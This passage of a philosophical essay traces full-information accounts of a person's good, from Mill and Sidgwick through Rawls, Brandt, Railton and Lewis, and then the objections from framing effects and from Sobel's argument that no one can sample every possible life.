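# Full-information accounts of a person's good and the objection that no single self can know everything

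## The idea of informed desire, from Mill to Rawls

Full-information accounts of well-being hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant to the lives she might lead. Well-being, or a person's good, is what makes a life go well for the person living it, as distinct from what is morally right. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century English philosophers John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, and by the 1980s many moral philosophers and some economists held a version of it. In 1994 and 1995, David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that no single person could hold all the knowledge it requires. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used the idea in proposals about what a very capable AI should do on people's behalf, and some of the objections may apply to those proposals too.

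### From actual to informed desire

In a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 use the ordinary example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. Nobody thinks drinking the bleach would be good for her, so a person's good does not seem to be simply whatever she wants. Her desire seems to rest on a mistake and would seemingly vanish if she knew what was in the glass. So perhaps her good depends on her informed desires, the desires she would have if she had some specified knowledge that she may now lack.

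The bleach case alone does not require that step, because she wants the drink as a means to quenching her thirst, and a theorist could count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives a case where this reply fails. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for itself, but he would still be better off not eating it. The standard answer is that he would probably stop wanting the pie if he knew, and vividly appreciated, what it would do to him.

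Heathwood points out that a theory of actual desires can do without this answer. On such a theory, eating the pie is good for the man in itself but bad for him all things considered, because the illness will frustrate a great many of his other desires. This explanation doesn't depend on the psychological guess that knowledge would end the craving. It seems a good reply, at least for mistaken desires.

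A theory based on actual desires has more difficulty when a person lacks the relevant desire altogether. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple if he tried it but now has no desire to. Eating some would benefit him without satisfying any present desire. A defender of actual desires has to appeal to the desire he would acquire while eating it, which already goes beyond what he wants now. Similarly, most people have never tried, and have no feelings about, most of the occupations, places and kinds of company their lives might contain. A theory that only corrected false beliefs would make a person's good depend on what she had happened to encounter.

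Informed-desire theories keep desires, despite correcting them so much, because of a commitment to subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for a person because of her own desires or similar attitudes. Sobel stresses that, for a subjectivist, a person's desires make things good for her, which is a stronger claim than that they reliably match her good. Moving to informed desires keeps that commitment and changes only which desires count.

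Even fully informed desires do not all count towards a person's well-being. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether you would rather see 10,000 acres of rain forest preserved or your career get an important boost. A fully informed person can choose the forest without thinking that it would do more for her own life than the career boost. If every informed desire counted towards well-being, deliberate self-sacrifice would be impossible. Full-information theorists therefore usually exclude some desires, especially moral ones, though Sobel thinks that none of them has drawn the line convincingly.

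### Knowing facts and knowing what something is like

Someone who has never tasted pineapple could learn from a chemist everything about the fruit's sugars and acids and how they act on the tongue, and still have no idea whether he would like it. The best-known illustration of this gap, from the philosophy of mind, is the case of Mary in Jackson's (1982) *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what goes on when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Jackson finds it obvious that she will learn something when she leaves the room, and adds that the same argument works for taste, hearing and bodily sensation.

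Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the thesis that all correct information is physical information, but he later gave the argument up. Other philosophers reply that Mary gains no new factual knowledge when she leaves the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry lists proposals that she instead gains an ability or an acquaintance with something. A theory of well-being doesn't need to settle this dispute, because whatever Mary gains, she lacked it before and would want it before choosing between a life with colour and a life without. This can be called first-hand knowledge, which means knowing what an experience or a way of life is like from having it, as distinct from knowing facts about it. If informed desires have to rest on first-hand knowledge, then giving someone a very long list of true sentences will not make her desires informed.

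### Mill's competent judges

Mill had built a test on first-hand knowledge more than a century earlier. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answered the charge that a morality founded on pleasure is fit only for swine by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount. To compare the quality of two pleasures, he relies on the people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they are morally obliged to, that one is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill discounts the opinion of a pig or a fool who disagrees with Socrates, because they know only their own side of the question.

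Mill's judges must have experienced both higher and lower pleasures and be equally capable of enjoying both. He needs the second condition because he admits that many people start out with an enthusiasm for everything noble and later sink into indolence and selfishness. He explains this by saying that the capacity for the nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" which dies without exercise. On his account, by the time these people devote themselves to the lower pleasures, they are no longer competent to judge. This may well be true of some of them, but it also makes the verdict hard to overturn, since anyone who tries both and prefers the lower can be suspected of having lost the capacity for the higher. Mill also grants that many people have "broken down in an ineffectual attempt to combine both", which gives some reason to worry about the judges he relies on.

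The panel's verdict might be evidence that one pleasure is better than another, or it might be what makes that pleasure better. The first is an evidential use of an informed person's preference, which treats it like a doctor's opinion that a bone is broken, evidence of a break that was there before she looked. The second is a constitutive use, which treats the preference like the votes in a song contest, which make one song the winner. Subjectivists need the constitutive use. Sobel places Mill on their side and calls Mill's words conclusive, because Mill introduces the test as an answer to the question of "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another".

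"Conclusive" looks too strong. A page or so later, Mill defends the test by asking how we could determine which of two pains is more acute except by the vote of those who have felt both. A vote does not make one pain sharper than another, so in that passage at least, the judges seem to be reporting which pain is sharper. Mill also says that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, which fits poorly with the idea that preference settles the matter whatever its object. Later subjectivists could adopt his test without settling what he meant by it.

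A full-information theory can be used to define what is valuable for someone or as a method of finding it out. Muehlhauser and crazy88 observe that a definition has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, while a method only has to be reasonably accurate.

### Sidgwick's forecast

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), begins from Thomas Hobbes's claim that each man calls good whatever he desires. He narrows the question to what a man wants for himself and for its own sake, then considers how such desires go wrong. A man may drink champagne that he knows will disagree with him. The bad effects are "not fore-felt", so knowing about them does not move him as the effects themselves will. Or he may get exactly what he wanted and find it worthless. Sidgwick also notes that prudent people curb their desires for what they cannot get, such as fine weather or great wealth, without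 thinking these things any less good.

So Sidgwick replaces the desired with the desirable, which is what a person would desire, in proportion to how desirable it is, if he thought he could get it by acting and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. The champagne drinker lacked the emotional part of this forecast. Mary lacks something similar in her room, but she has to go outside and look to get it, whereas Sidgwick expects imagination to supply it.

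That definition covers a single result taken by itself, and a result can be everything a person hoped for and still lead to ruin. Sidgwick defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now want and pursue overall if the consequences of every course open to him were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination at the present point ...".

The closing words of that definition require a man to compare his possible courses of action in the present, before any of them has affected him. Sidgwick does not think it enough that a man never comes to regret what he did, because some conduct changes what people are inclined to want, and a man who has sunk into the life of a "contented pig" regrets nothing. Sidgwick calls the definition elaborate and says it is somewhat paradoxical to claim that this is what people ordinarily mean by a man's good. He also notes that it is "entirely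 interpretable in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical". It contains no separate judgment of value or dictate of reason, which was much of its appeal to later subjectivists.

### Did Sidgwick accept his own definition?

Many philosophers have taken this for Sidgwick's settled view. Shaver (1997), in *Sidgwick's False Friends*, lists John Rawls, Richard Brandt, Rosati and Sobel among them and argues that they are wrong. Just after giving the definition, which he allows is admissible, Sidgwick says that common sense gives the calm desire for one's good on the whole authority over desires that conflict with it. He ends with a different definition, on which my good is what I should practically desire if my desires were "in harmony with reason" and I considered my own existence alone. Hurka (2014), in *Common Themes*, reads him similarly, as holding that my good is what I ought to desire when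 I consider only states of myself. The text supports Shaver and Hurka, and the change is significant because "ought" and "reason" bring back the judgment of value that the earlier definition avoided.

Shaver explains the change by weakness of will. A man may know everything about his options and still give in to the nearer pleasure, and what he would then do seems to be neither what he had reason to do nor his good. Sobel (1997), reviewing the paper, found it plausible that Sidgwick had this worry but denied that it was a good one. A weak-willed person knows, or thinks she knows, which option is best for her and fails to choose it, but the theory defines her good by her preferences, not her choices. Weakness of will is therefore a threat only if people's choices define their preferences, which few philosophers accept. Sobel adds that Sidgwick may have been worried that a person's most intense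 desire at a given moment can differ from her calm and lasting one. In that case, the theorist can restrict the account to informed desires that are stable over time, or appeal to what the informed person wants herself to want.

This works for the theory as Sobel would state it, but less well for Sidgwick's own definition. Sidgwick had limited himself to desire that "becomes practical in volition", and his definition refers to what a man would desire and seek. Someone with complete knowledge and a weak will seeks the wrong thing. To save the definition, one has to drop the reference to seeking and then identify which of several competing desires is authoritative without relying on the word "reason". Sobel says that neither Shaver nor Sidgwick has given any grounds for thinking this impossible, which is fair, but it still has to be done. He suggests that the weakness of Sidgwick's case may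 partly explain why the account Sidgwick rejected became his legacy on the subject.

### Rawls, Harsanyi and the shared assumption

Rawls adopted the rejected definition and credited it to Sidgwick. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose with "deliberative rationality", after reviewing what it would be like to carry out each plan open to him, with all the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the informed preferences she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best one, but his informed preference is for medicine A. Harsanyi accepts that nobody can observe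 informed preferences directly and calls them theoretical constructs. Between 1979 and 1989, Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis each published their own account of the informed person.

Sidgwick and Rawls demand much more of the person judging than Mill did. Mill relied on many judges, each of whom had to know only the two pleasures being compared, so no one had to know everything. Sidgwick requires one person to have the consequences of every possible course of action in mind at once, and to feel them as well as know them. Rawls is the most explicit about his requirements. He assumes that a person can envisage the alternatives open to him, that he can work out which of any two plans he prefers or whether he is indifferent, and that his preferences are transitive, so that if he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C. Rawls remarks that this accords with the familiar notion of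 rationality and declines to examine it further. The assumption is harmless for a choice between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris, which is Rawls's own example. But when the options are whole lives, and knowing them properly includes knowing what they are like to live, it requires one mind to hold all of them together and compare them.

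## Three constructions of the informed self, and the problem of how facts are presented, 1979 to 1995

Sidgwick and Rawls described what an informed person would know but said little about how that knowledge would change what he wanted. Brandt, Railton and Lewis each worked this out in more detail. They disagree about what the informed person knows and in what form he knows it. They also disagree about whether to look at what he wants for himself or what he would want for the person who lacks his knowledge.

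### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt, an American moral philosopher, wanted to replace the word "good" in ethics with something psychologists could in principle test. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed to ask what a person would rationally desire, and claimed that this question serves every purpose for which philosophers have needed the word "good". The plan works only if the word "rational" does not itself imply a value judgment, so Brandt defined a rational desire by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes his description of it as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way", and at an appropriate time.

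The name is misleading, as Sennett points out, because Brandt has no particular school of therapy in mind. He noticed that many therapies change what patients do partly by making them face facts, and inferred that facing facts can change the underlying desires too. He took only this use of facts from the therapies.

Brandt limits the procedure to available information, by which he means what the science of the person's own day accepts, whatever else publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. The person doesn't have to know facts that no one has yet discovered. An item of available information is relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. This test is causal and requires no judgment about which facts ought to matter.

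The person then repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and without doubting them. Suppose she smokes and enjoys it. Each time she thinks of lighting a cigarette, she pictures in detail what smoke does to the lungs. One such thought would probably not change a habit of twenty years, but several hundred might make cigarettes less attractive. Brandt rules out any influence from a therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. If a doctor she admired told her that smoking was disgusting, she might well give it up, but partly because of the doctor's values.

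Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive this treatment, and rational otherwise. He applies the test to intrinsic desires, those for things wanted for their own sake, where it is least obvious that facts could have any effect. He thinks exaggerated desires left over from early deprivation would often fade under the treatment. A man who grew up poor, for example, may want far more money than he has any use for.

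But a desire can also survive because it is deeply ingrained. Brandt admits that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them, and he accepts that "these qualify as rational" by his definition. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. He describes an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If no fact can weaken the craving, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett suggests adding a category of non-rational desires, which the facts leave unchanged. Irrational desires would be those that the facts alter, and rational desires those that the facts create or strengthen.

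This is tidier, but it is not clear that it helps a theory of a person's good. Many ordinary likings, such as a fondness for the sea, probably belong in the third category, and a theory that excluded them would leave out much of what is good for people. Brandt also has a partial reply about the alcoholic. The man presumably still wants his family and his job, and those desires also survive the treatment. Drinking can therefore be bad for him on balance, even if the craving is rational when considered alone.

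The opposite worry is that enough repetition could wear out any desire. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes Brandt's answer that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that "would" is already hypothetical, so Brandt has not distinguished what would happen from what conceivably might. This seems too quick. A wine glass would break if you dropped it and a rubber ball would not, although neither has been dropped and one can conceive of either breaking. Brandt can draw the same distinction for desires. But he still needs a way to tell a desire that fades because of what the facts are from one that fades because the person is sick of hearing about them, and the word "actually" does not provide it.

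### Asking the informed person for advice

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the person far more information than Brandt does. He starts from an actual individual, A, whose wants may reflect ignorance or confusion. He then imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, and of the laws of nature that bear on them. A+ also makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Later writers call someone in A+'s position a person's fully informed self. Railton also differs from Brandt in how he defines a person's good. He holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation.

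Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated but cannot tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would further upset his stomach and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon put Lonnie right and even help with the homesickness, how distasteful Lonnie would find them, and what will happen if Lonnie goes without. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want to want clear fluids if he were to take Lonnie's place. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, even though he craves milk.

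What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself can differ from what is good for Lonnie. For example, if a woman wants to see a film this evening and doesn't know when it starts, it would be good for her to look up the session times. Her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. If the informed self's desires for itself determined what is good for her, looking up the times would not be good for her, even though she would probably miss the film without doing so. But if her informed self considers what it would want in her position, not knowing the times, it would want to look them up. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. A+ wants no more information because he knows he has it all, but he might still want to want more if he were in A's place.

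The problem arises even for things people want for their own sake, not only for means such as looking up session times to see a film. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self may want to tackle a hard problem entirely for its own sake, but that desire has little bearing on what would be a good life for the labourer. Full-information accounts that follow Railton in looking to what the informed self would want the actual person to want are called ideal advisor accounts.

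Shemmer objects that Railton gives the informed self no standard for turning his own preferences into advice for the actual person. An informed self with a trained palate, for example, wants fine wine for himself but not for the actual person, who would not enjoy it enough to justify the price. Explaining this adjustment by goodwill would be circular, because goodwill towards someone means wanting to promote his well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer adds that an informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the actual person might be perverse.

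The wording of *Moral Realism* gives Railton a fairly good reply to this. A+ considers what to want on the supposition that he will himself be in A's condition, so if he recommends pointless toil, he is recommending it for himself. Ordinary concern for his own future would largely serve the purpose that Shemmer assigns to goodwill. The reply assumes that A+ can imagine being in A's place without bringing his own refined tastes along, but Railton says it may be psychologically impossible for A+ to set his present desires aside entirely.

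It is also hard to say whether Railton treats an informed preference as constituting a person's good or as evidence of it. He holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for Lonnie, and that Lonnie-Plus's wants do not. The same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he does. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might put the chance of a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium at one fifth, but she does so because the laws of physics make it one fifth, and her judgment doesn't explain the physics.

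The comparison is limited because physicists can say what makes the chance one fifth without mentioning an informed physicist, whereas Railton picks out the facts that count by their connection with what Lonnie-Plus would want. If Lonnie-Plus reacted differently to the same body and dehydration, different things would be good for Lonnie. The informed self's reactions therefore still determine what is good for someone, though less directly than in Brandt's account, so it matters a good deal whether those reactions are reliable.

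### Imaginative acquaintance

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discuss the idea that a thing has value if people would be disposed to take a favourable attitude to it under suitable conditions. In his part of the symposium, Lewis proposes that something is a value exactly when people would be inclined to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict who desires his drug but wishes that he did not therefore doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal, on his account, when people have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

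Michael Smith notes in his part of the symposium that Lewis was analysing value in general, so Lewis's account covers more than well-being. To get a theory of a person's good from it, one would have to restrict it to what that person would value for her own life.

Imaginative acquaintance is closer to Sidgwick's "emotional" forecast than to anything in Brandt. Someone wondering whether to move to the country might collect figures on rents and journey times, and might also spend an hour picturing a wet Tuesday in February with nobody to talk to. Lewis relies on the second exercise. According to Sobel, Lewis reasons that people already do this when they are unsure whether something would be good for them, and that they assume it improves their judgment, which seems true to life. Relying on imagination also makes Lewis's informed person much less superhuman than Railton's, because she does not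 need to know every fact about herself and her circumstances.

Problems arise when acquaintance with one option excludes acquaintance with another, as may happen with a life of settled religious faith and a life without faith. To imagine the first fully, a person has to imagine having no doubts, and she may be unable to do that while keeping in mind how things look to an unbeliever. Lewis's definition still works for each life separately. She could become acquainted with faith on one occasion and with unbelief on another, and she might be disposed to value both. But on neither occasion would she know both well enough to rank them. Alternatively, the fullest possible acquaintance might mean the fullest she can have with both at once, and she would then have to rank them from two incomplete pictures. Neither reading is much help to someone who can live only one of the lives.

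The three constructions compare as follows.

| | What the person knows | How she knows it | Whose desire counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The science of her day, other public evidence and logic, so far as they would affect her desires | She brings each fact to mind vividly and repeatedly | Her own desires for herself, once they have survived the treatment |
| Railton | Everything about herself and her circumstances, including the relevant laws of nature | Completely and vividly, with unlimited powers of imagination | Her informed self's desires about what her actual self should want |
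| Lewis | What the thing in question would be like | She imagines it as fully as possible | Her own desires about what to desire |

### Facts have to come in some form

Brandt, Railton and Lewis all want the person to have the facts vividly in mind, and their accounts require that her reaction would then be reasonably definite. David Velleman (1988) argues in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that it would not be, because nobody can think about a fact without representing it in some way, and different representations of the same fact move people differently.

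A patient considering an operation can tell herself that 90 people in 100 survive it or that 10 in 100 die. She may know that these statements are equivalent and still find the first encouraging and the second frightening. Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness doesn't rule out either statement, since both can be made vivid. Nor does his ban on evaluative language, since neither contains any. If her desire for the operation would survive repeated exposure to one statement but not to the other, the same desire is both rational and irrational by Brandt's procedure.

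The way a fact is presented can also include whose life it seems to be about. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, describes Jackie, who thinks her life could not be going better and doesn't know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly her position and tells a friend that the woman's life is most pitiable. Then she goes home and discovers the affair. She may now judge that her own life is not pitiable, since it also contains friendships and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell wonders whether her verdict on the film was impartial or merely cold, and whether her verdict on herself shows greater sensitivity or a defence mechanism. The case does not isolate the effect of presentation, which is Velleman's concern, because Jackie knows much more about her own life than about the woman's. But she would plausibly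 judge the two lives differently even if she knew just as much about both.

A defender could say that the informed person should consider the facts in every form. The patient should think about both the 90 and the 10, and perhaps when she sees that the two numbers describe the same fact, her fear and relief will settle into one stable attitude. This probably works for simple cases, but in harder ones her final attitude may depend on which form she met first or how long she spent on each. This is an instance of order dependence, the possibility that the same information, taken in a different order, leaves a person with different values.

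Railton had already seen this danger in 1986 and tried to limit it in a footnote. He points out that we seem to have definite answers about how a small change in belief would affect someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so we might be able to extrapolate step by step to A+, provided that the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'". He adds that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing everything that A+ believes might also fix most of what he wants.

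This second argument depends on another "big if", that the description of A+ fixes all his beliefs. Railton says it might, "at least, given a choice of language". With that qualification he concedes a good deal to Velleman, because if someone has to choose the language in which A+ holds his beliefs, and the choice affects what A+ wants, then a person's good depends partly on a choice that has nothing to do with her.

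A better reply is that some ways of presenting an option are more accurate than others. In Sobel's view, the informed person is given information and experience to show her what an option would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure that she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They don't need a view about which flavour ought to win. Similarly, a theorist can discount the effects of a frightening sentence without first deciding that the operation is a good idea, because the patient learns nothing from the fright about what having the operation would be like.

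This gives a principled way to choose among representations, at least where the facts concern experience. The most faithful way to represent six weeks' convalescence is presumably to have the person live through it. This works less well for facts outside the person's experience. If Jackie never finds out about the affair, living her life will not acquaint her with it, so the informed self has to learn of it in some other form. A theorist who adopts this reply also has to give the informed person first-hand knowledge of her options, and she may have a great many.

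Finally, a defender could accept that there is sometimes no answer. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case several alternatives are equally good for A. A defender could extend this by saying that an option is definitely better for a person only if she would prefer it under every accurate presentation of the facts. This would be a modest concession if the presentation rarely changed her preferences about anything important, but if it changed them about careers and marriages, the theory would offer little guidance on the choices where people most want it.

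### When vivid awareness misleads

Allan Gibbard (1990) raises a different difficulty in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. He thinks vivid awareness can distort a person's desires as well as correct them. Someone having dinner with friends might lose all wish to eat in company if she vividly pictured what was going on inside everyone's digestive tract. She would be thinking about facts she normally ignores, but it is hard to believe she would have discovered that dinner with friends was never good for her.

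Brandt can't dismiss the facts about her friends' innards as irrelevant, because on his definition a fact is relevant if thinking about it would change the desire, and thinking about these would. He could give up the causal test and count only the facts that ought to affect her wish to dine, but that would bring in the kind of value judgment he designed the procedure to avoid.

He could instead appeal to repetition. Medical students who feel ill at their first dissection can usually eat lunch by the end of term, and a diner who thought about intestines several hundred times might recover her appetite. This may well be right about disgust, but repetition can dull any kind of reaction, including ones that seem appropriate. A person who pictured the inside of a slaughterhouse often enough might stop minding that too, and the procedure does not distinguish getting over a distraction from growing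 callous.

Railton is in a stronger position here, for the same reason as with the session times. A diner's fully informed self may be so conscious of innards that it would rather eat alone, but it also knows that the actual diner won't be thinking about them and will enjoy the evening. So it can want her to want to go. Lewis has a similar answer. A diner who has lost her appetite may still wish she had it, and on his view what she values depends on that wish.

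The informed self's own disgust may still affect its advice. Railton describes this as a problem of measurement. Giving someone the knowledge needed to reveal his interests may disturb his psychology and alter what we hoped to observe, as happens on a smaller scale when a survey leads people to reconsider their preferences. He concludes that we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for the disturbance.

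This sort of correction makes sense if the person's good exists independently of the measurement, as a patient's temperature does before a cold thermometer touches her. It makes less sense if her good depends on the informed self's reactions, because we would then need another way to tell which of those reactions are undisturbed. Railton can perhaps appeal to his view that facts about the actual person ground her interests. But he also uses the informed self to identify the relevant facts, so it is not clear how independent of that self her interests are.

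### Are informed desires better desires?

Don Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, considers why anyone would give informed desires special authority. Part of their appeal is the thought that they are improved desires, but Loeb argues that Brandt's account doesn't justify that thought. The alcoholic and the diner seem to support him. The alcoholic's craving passes Brandt's test because it is too deeply rooted for facts to change, and the diner's wish for company may fail because of a fact that has no bearing on whether the evening is worth having. Neither result gives us much reason to trust one desire over another.

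Brandt could reply that he never promised any richer kind of improvement. A desire that withstands all the available facts is free of at least one kind of fault, and asking for more means appealing to a standard other than facts and logic. This reply is consistent, but it makes it harder to see why a person should care whether her desires pass his test.

Loeb allows that Railton does better. A+ understands A's situation and judges what it would be best to want there, which is much more like correcting a desire than subjecting it to a treatment. Railton doesn't claim that other people will always see the results as improvements. He accepts that some people might be "put together in a way" that makes rather unappealing things essential to their flourishing. He would rather call such things morally bad or ugly than deny that they could be good for anyone.

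According to Loeb, Railton gains this advantage only by giving up the link between a person's good and her motivation. Many philosophers accept internalism about a person's good, which requires that what is good for someone be something she can care about. Brandt's account seems to meet this requirement, since the person herself would have the desire after the treatment. On Railton's account, something could be good for a person even though nobody wants it. Lonnie wants milk instead of the drink that would be good for him. Lonnie-Plus, who is not in Lonnie's condition, need not want any drink for himself and only wants Lonnie to want the right one.

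Railton thinks enough of a link remains. When you wonder whether something you want is really good for you, you usually suspect that you know too little or haven't thought clearly. You would presumably be reassured to learn that you would still want yourself to want it if you were fully informed and rational, and more worried to learn the opposite. Railton admits that neither discovery is sure to change what you want, and that the effect may be "merely psychological". He replies that a naturalistic theory of value, one that explains value in terms of facts open to empirical study, starts from such psychological effects. This seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that you regard the fully informed person as someone whose opinion of your life should matter to you, and Rosati (1995) questions whether that person would still be you.

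Loeb's remaining objection is that Brandt limits the information a person faces to what the science of her day accepts, which makes her good depend on when she lives. Two people could have the same constitution and the same love of cigarettes, with one living in 1900 and the other in 1979. Smoking affects their lungs in the same way, but scientists had not yet established in 1900 that it causes lung cancer, so the first smoker's desire could survive Brandt's treatment while the second smoker's does not.

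A defender can reasonably say that the first smoker was not irrational, just as a doctor in 1900 was not incompetent for failing to prescribe penicillin. But Brandt offered "rationally desired" as a replacement for "good", and it sounds wrong to say that smoking was good for people until the research came out. He might answer that nobody can apply a standard that relies on undiscovered facts. This is a reason to treat the science of the day as our best evidence of what is good for people, but not to think that their good changes when the science does.

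The natural remedy is to drop the limit and give the informed person all the relevant facts, whether or not anyone has discovered them, as Railton does. The best answer to Velleman is that the most faithful way to represent an option is to experience it. Together, these imply that she has to know from the inside what each of her possible lives would be like. Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could know all this.

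## Sobel's argument that no one can sample every life, 1994

On a full-information account, a person's informed self has to know all the lives open to her well enough to rank them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no such self is possible and concludes that the approach is "unworkable". He also challenges a common form of consequentialism, the view that judges actions by how good their results are. Many consequentialists first determine how good each person's life is for her, then combine those judgments into a verdict about what to do. Earlier critics mostly attacked the second step, but Sobel considers the first at least as doubtful. If informed desire can't establish which of two lives is better for someone, a consequentialist who relies on it has no judgments to combine.

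### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. On a full-information account, one life is better for a person than another if her fully informed self would prefer it for her, given an accurate understanding of what both would be like for her.
2. Nobody can accurately understand what some lives are like without first-hand knowledge of them.
3. Living some lives removes the capacity to experience certain others as a person who had not lived the first ones would.
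4. So if the informed self lives her possible lives in sequence and remembers them, she will get a false impression of some of them, whatever the order.
5. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she has to recover all the memories before she can compare the lives, and there is no good reason to think she could then judge them properly.
6. So no informed self has preferences that could determine a person's good.

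A person's first kiss illustrates the third premise. She had it with one person, but she might have had it with any of several others, perhaps at a different age. Her informed self has to know what each of these would have been like as a first kiss. Once it has experienced one of them, it has already been kissed, so the next won't show how that kiss would have felt to a girl who had no idea what to expect.

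A mistake about a kiss would rarely change a ranking of whole lives, but the same problem arises with larger parts of a life. Suppose a woman could spend her life in a remote farming village without ever learning that anyone lives differently. Her ignorance of the alternatives would shape what that life is like. If she lived it after forty years as a surgeon in a large city, she would notice what the village lacks. Whether she was bored or relieved, she wouldn't have the experience of someone who has known only the village.

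Experience doesn't always distort in this way, and the third premise doesn't require it to. Someone who has eaten pineapple can still find out what mango is like. The conclusion also allows that people can judge some lives. Almost anyone's life would be worse with thirty years of untreated migraine than without it, and nobody has to sample both lives to know this. Sobel denies only that one point of view could have authority over all of a person's possible lives, but a theory that defines the person's good by such a point of view requires one to exist.

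### Learning about a life from a report

The simplest way to inform the self is to tell her about each life. She could read complete biographies of the villager and the surgeon, including what each thinks and feels each day. She doesn't live either life, so neither can spoil the other, and the third premise isn't a problem.

Descriptions of some lives do not convey what those lives are like, just as Mary's textbooks did not convey what it is like to see red. A woman without children may read and believe that she would love her daughter as she has never loved anyone, and still have no idea how much sleep, money and freedom that love would be worth to her.

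In his 2006 dissertation, *Development and Defense of a Desire-Satisfaction Conception of Well-Being*, Anton Tupa rejects the second premise. He holds that an informed self can assess a life from factual knowledge about it, without adopting the viewpoint of the person who lives it. He doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. His view has some plausibility, since people who have never had a kidney stone can learn from patients that the pain is dreadful and reasonably prefer to avoid it.

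But the patients' reports work partly because every patient gives the same verdict. Suppose the informed self reads that she would love her life as a nun, and also that she would love her life as a commodities trader. Each verdict rests on standards she would have acquired in that life. The nun thinks trading is empty, and the trader thinks the convent is a waste of a good mind. The informed self has to choose between these verdicts. If she has no first-hand knowledge of either life, she will probably fall back on the standards she started with, whose limits were a reason for idealizing her.

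Tupa's reply is therefore more useful for finding evidence of a person's good than for defining it. Reports can provide a good deal of evidence about which life would suit a person, even if they leave some hard cases open. But a theorist who adopts Tupa's view as a definition has to say that the preference a person forms from reports is authoritative even if living both lives would reverse it. This position is consistent, but a woman deciding whether to enter a convent would surely think the reversal mattered.

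### Living the lives one after another

In the serial model, the informed self lives one possible life from beginning to end, then another, and remembers each as she goes on. This gives her the first-hand knowledge that reports leave out.

Campbell gives a simple case in which this goes wrong. Suppose all of a person's possible lives include 1963. The news of President Kennedy's assassination surprises her in the first life she samples, but in every later life she already knows it is coming. She therefore finds out how the news would really have affected her only in the life she happened to sample first.

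Her memories would also change what she does. A woman who remembers a bad marriage is unlikely to accept the same man's proposal again. If she refuses him, she is no longer living the life she was supposed to sample. If something compels her to accept, she goes through the wedding with a dread that the actual bride did not feel.

Perhaps the theorist could avoid the distortion by choosing the right order. There are many to choose from, since even ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 orders. One life can be said to spoil another if having lived the first prevents someone from experiencing the second as a newcomer would. Years as a wine critic might spoil a life of happily drinking cheap wine, but not the reverse, so the informed self should drink the cheap wine first. In general, there is an order that spoils nothing unless the lives form a loop, in which A spoils B, B spoils C, and so on back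 to A.

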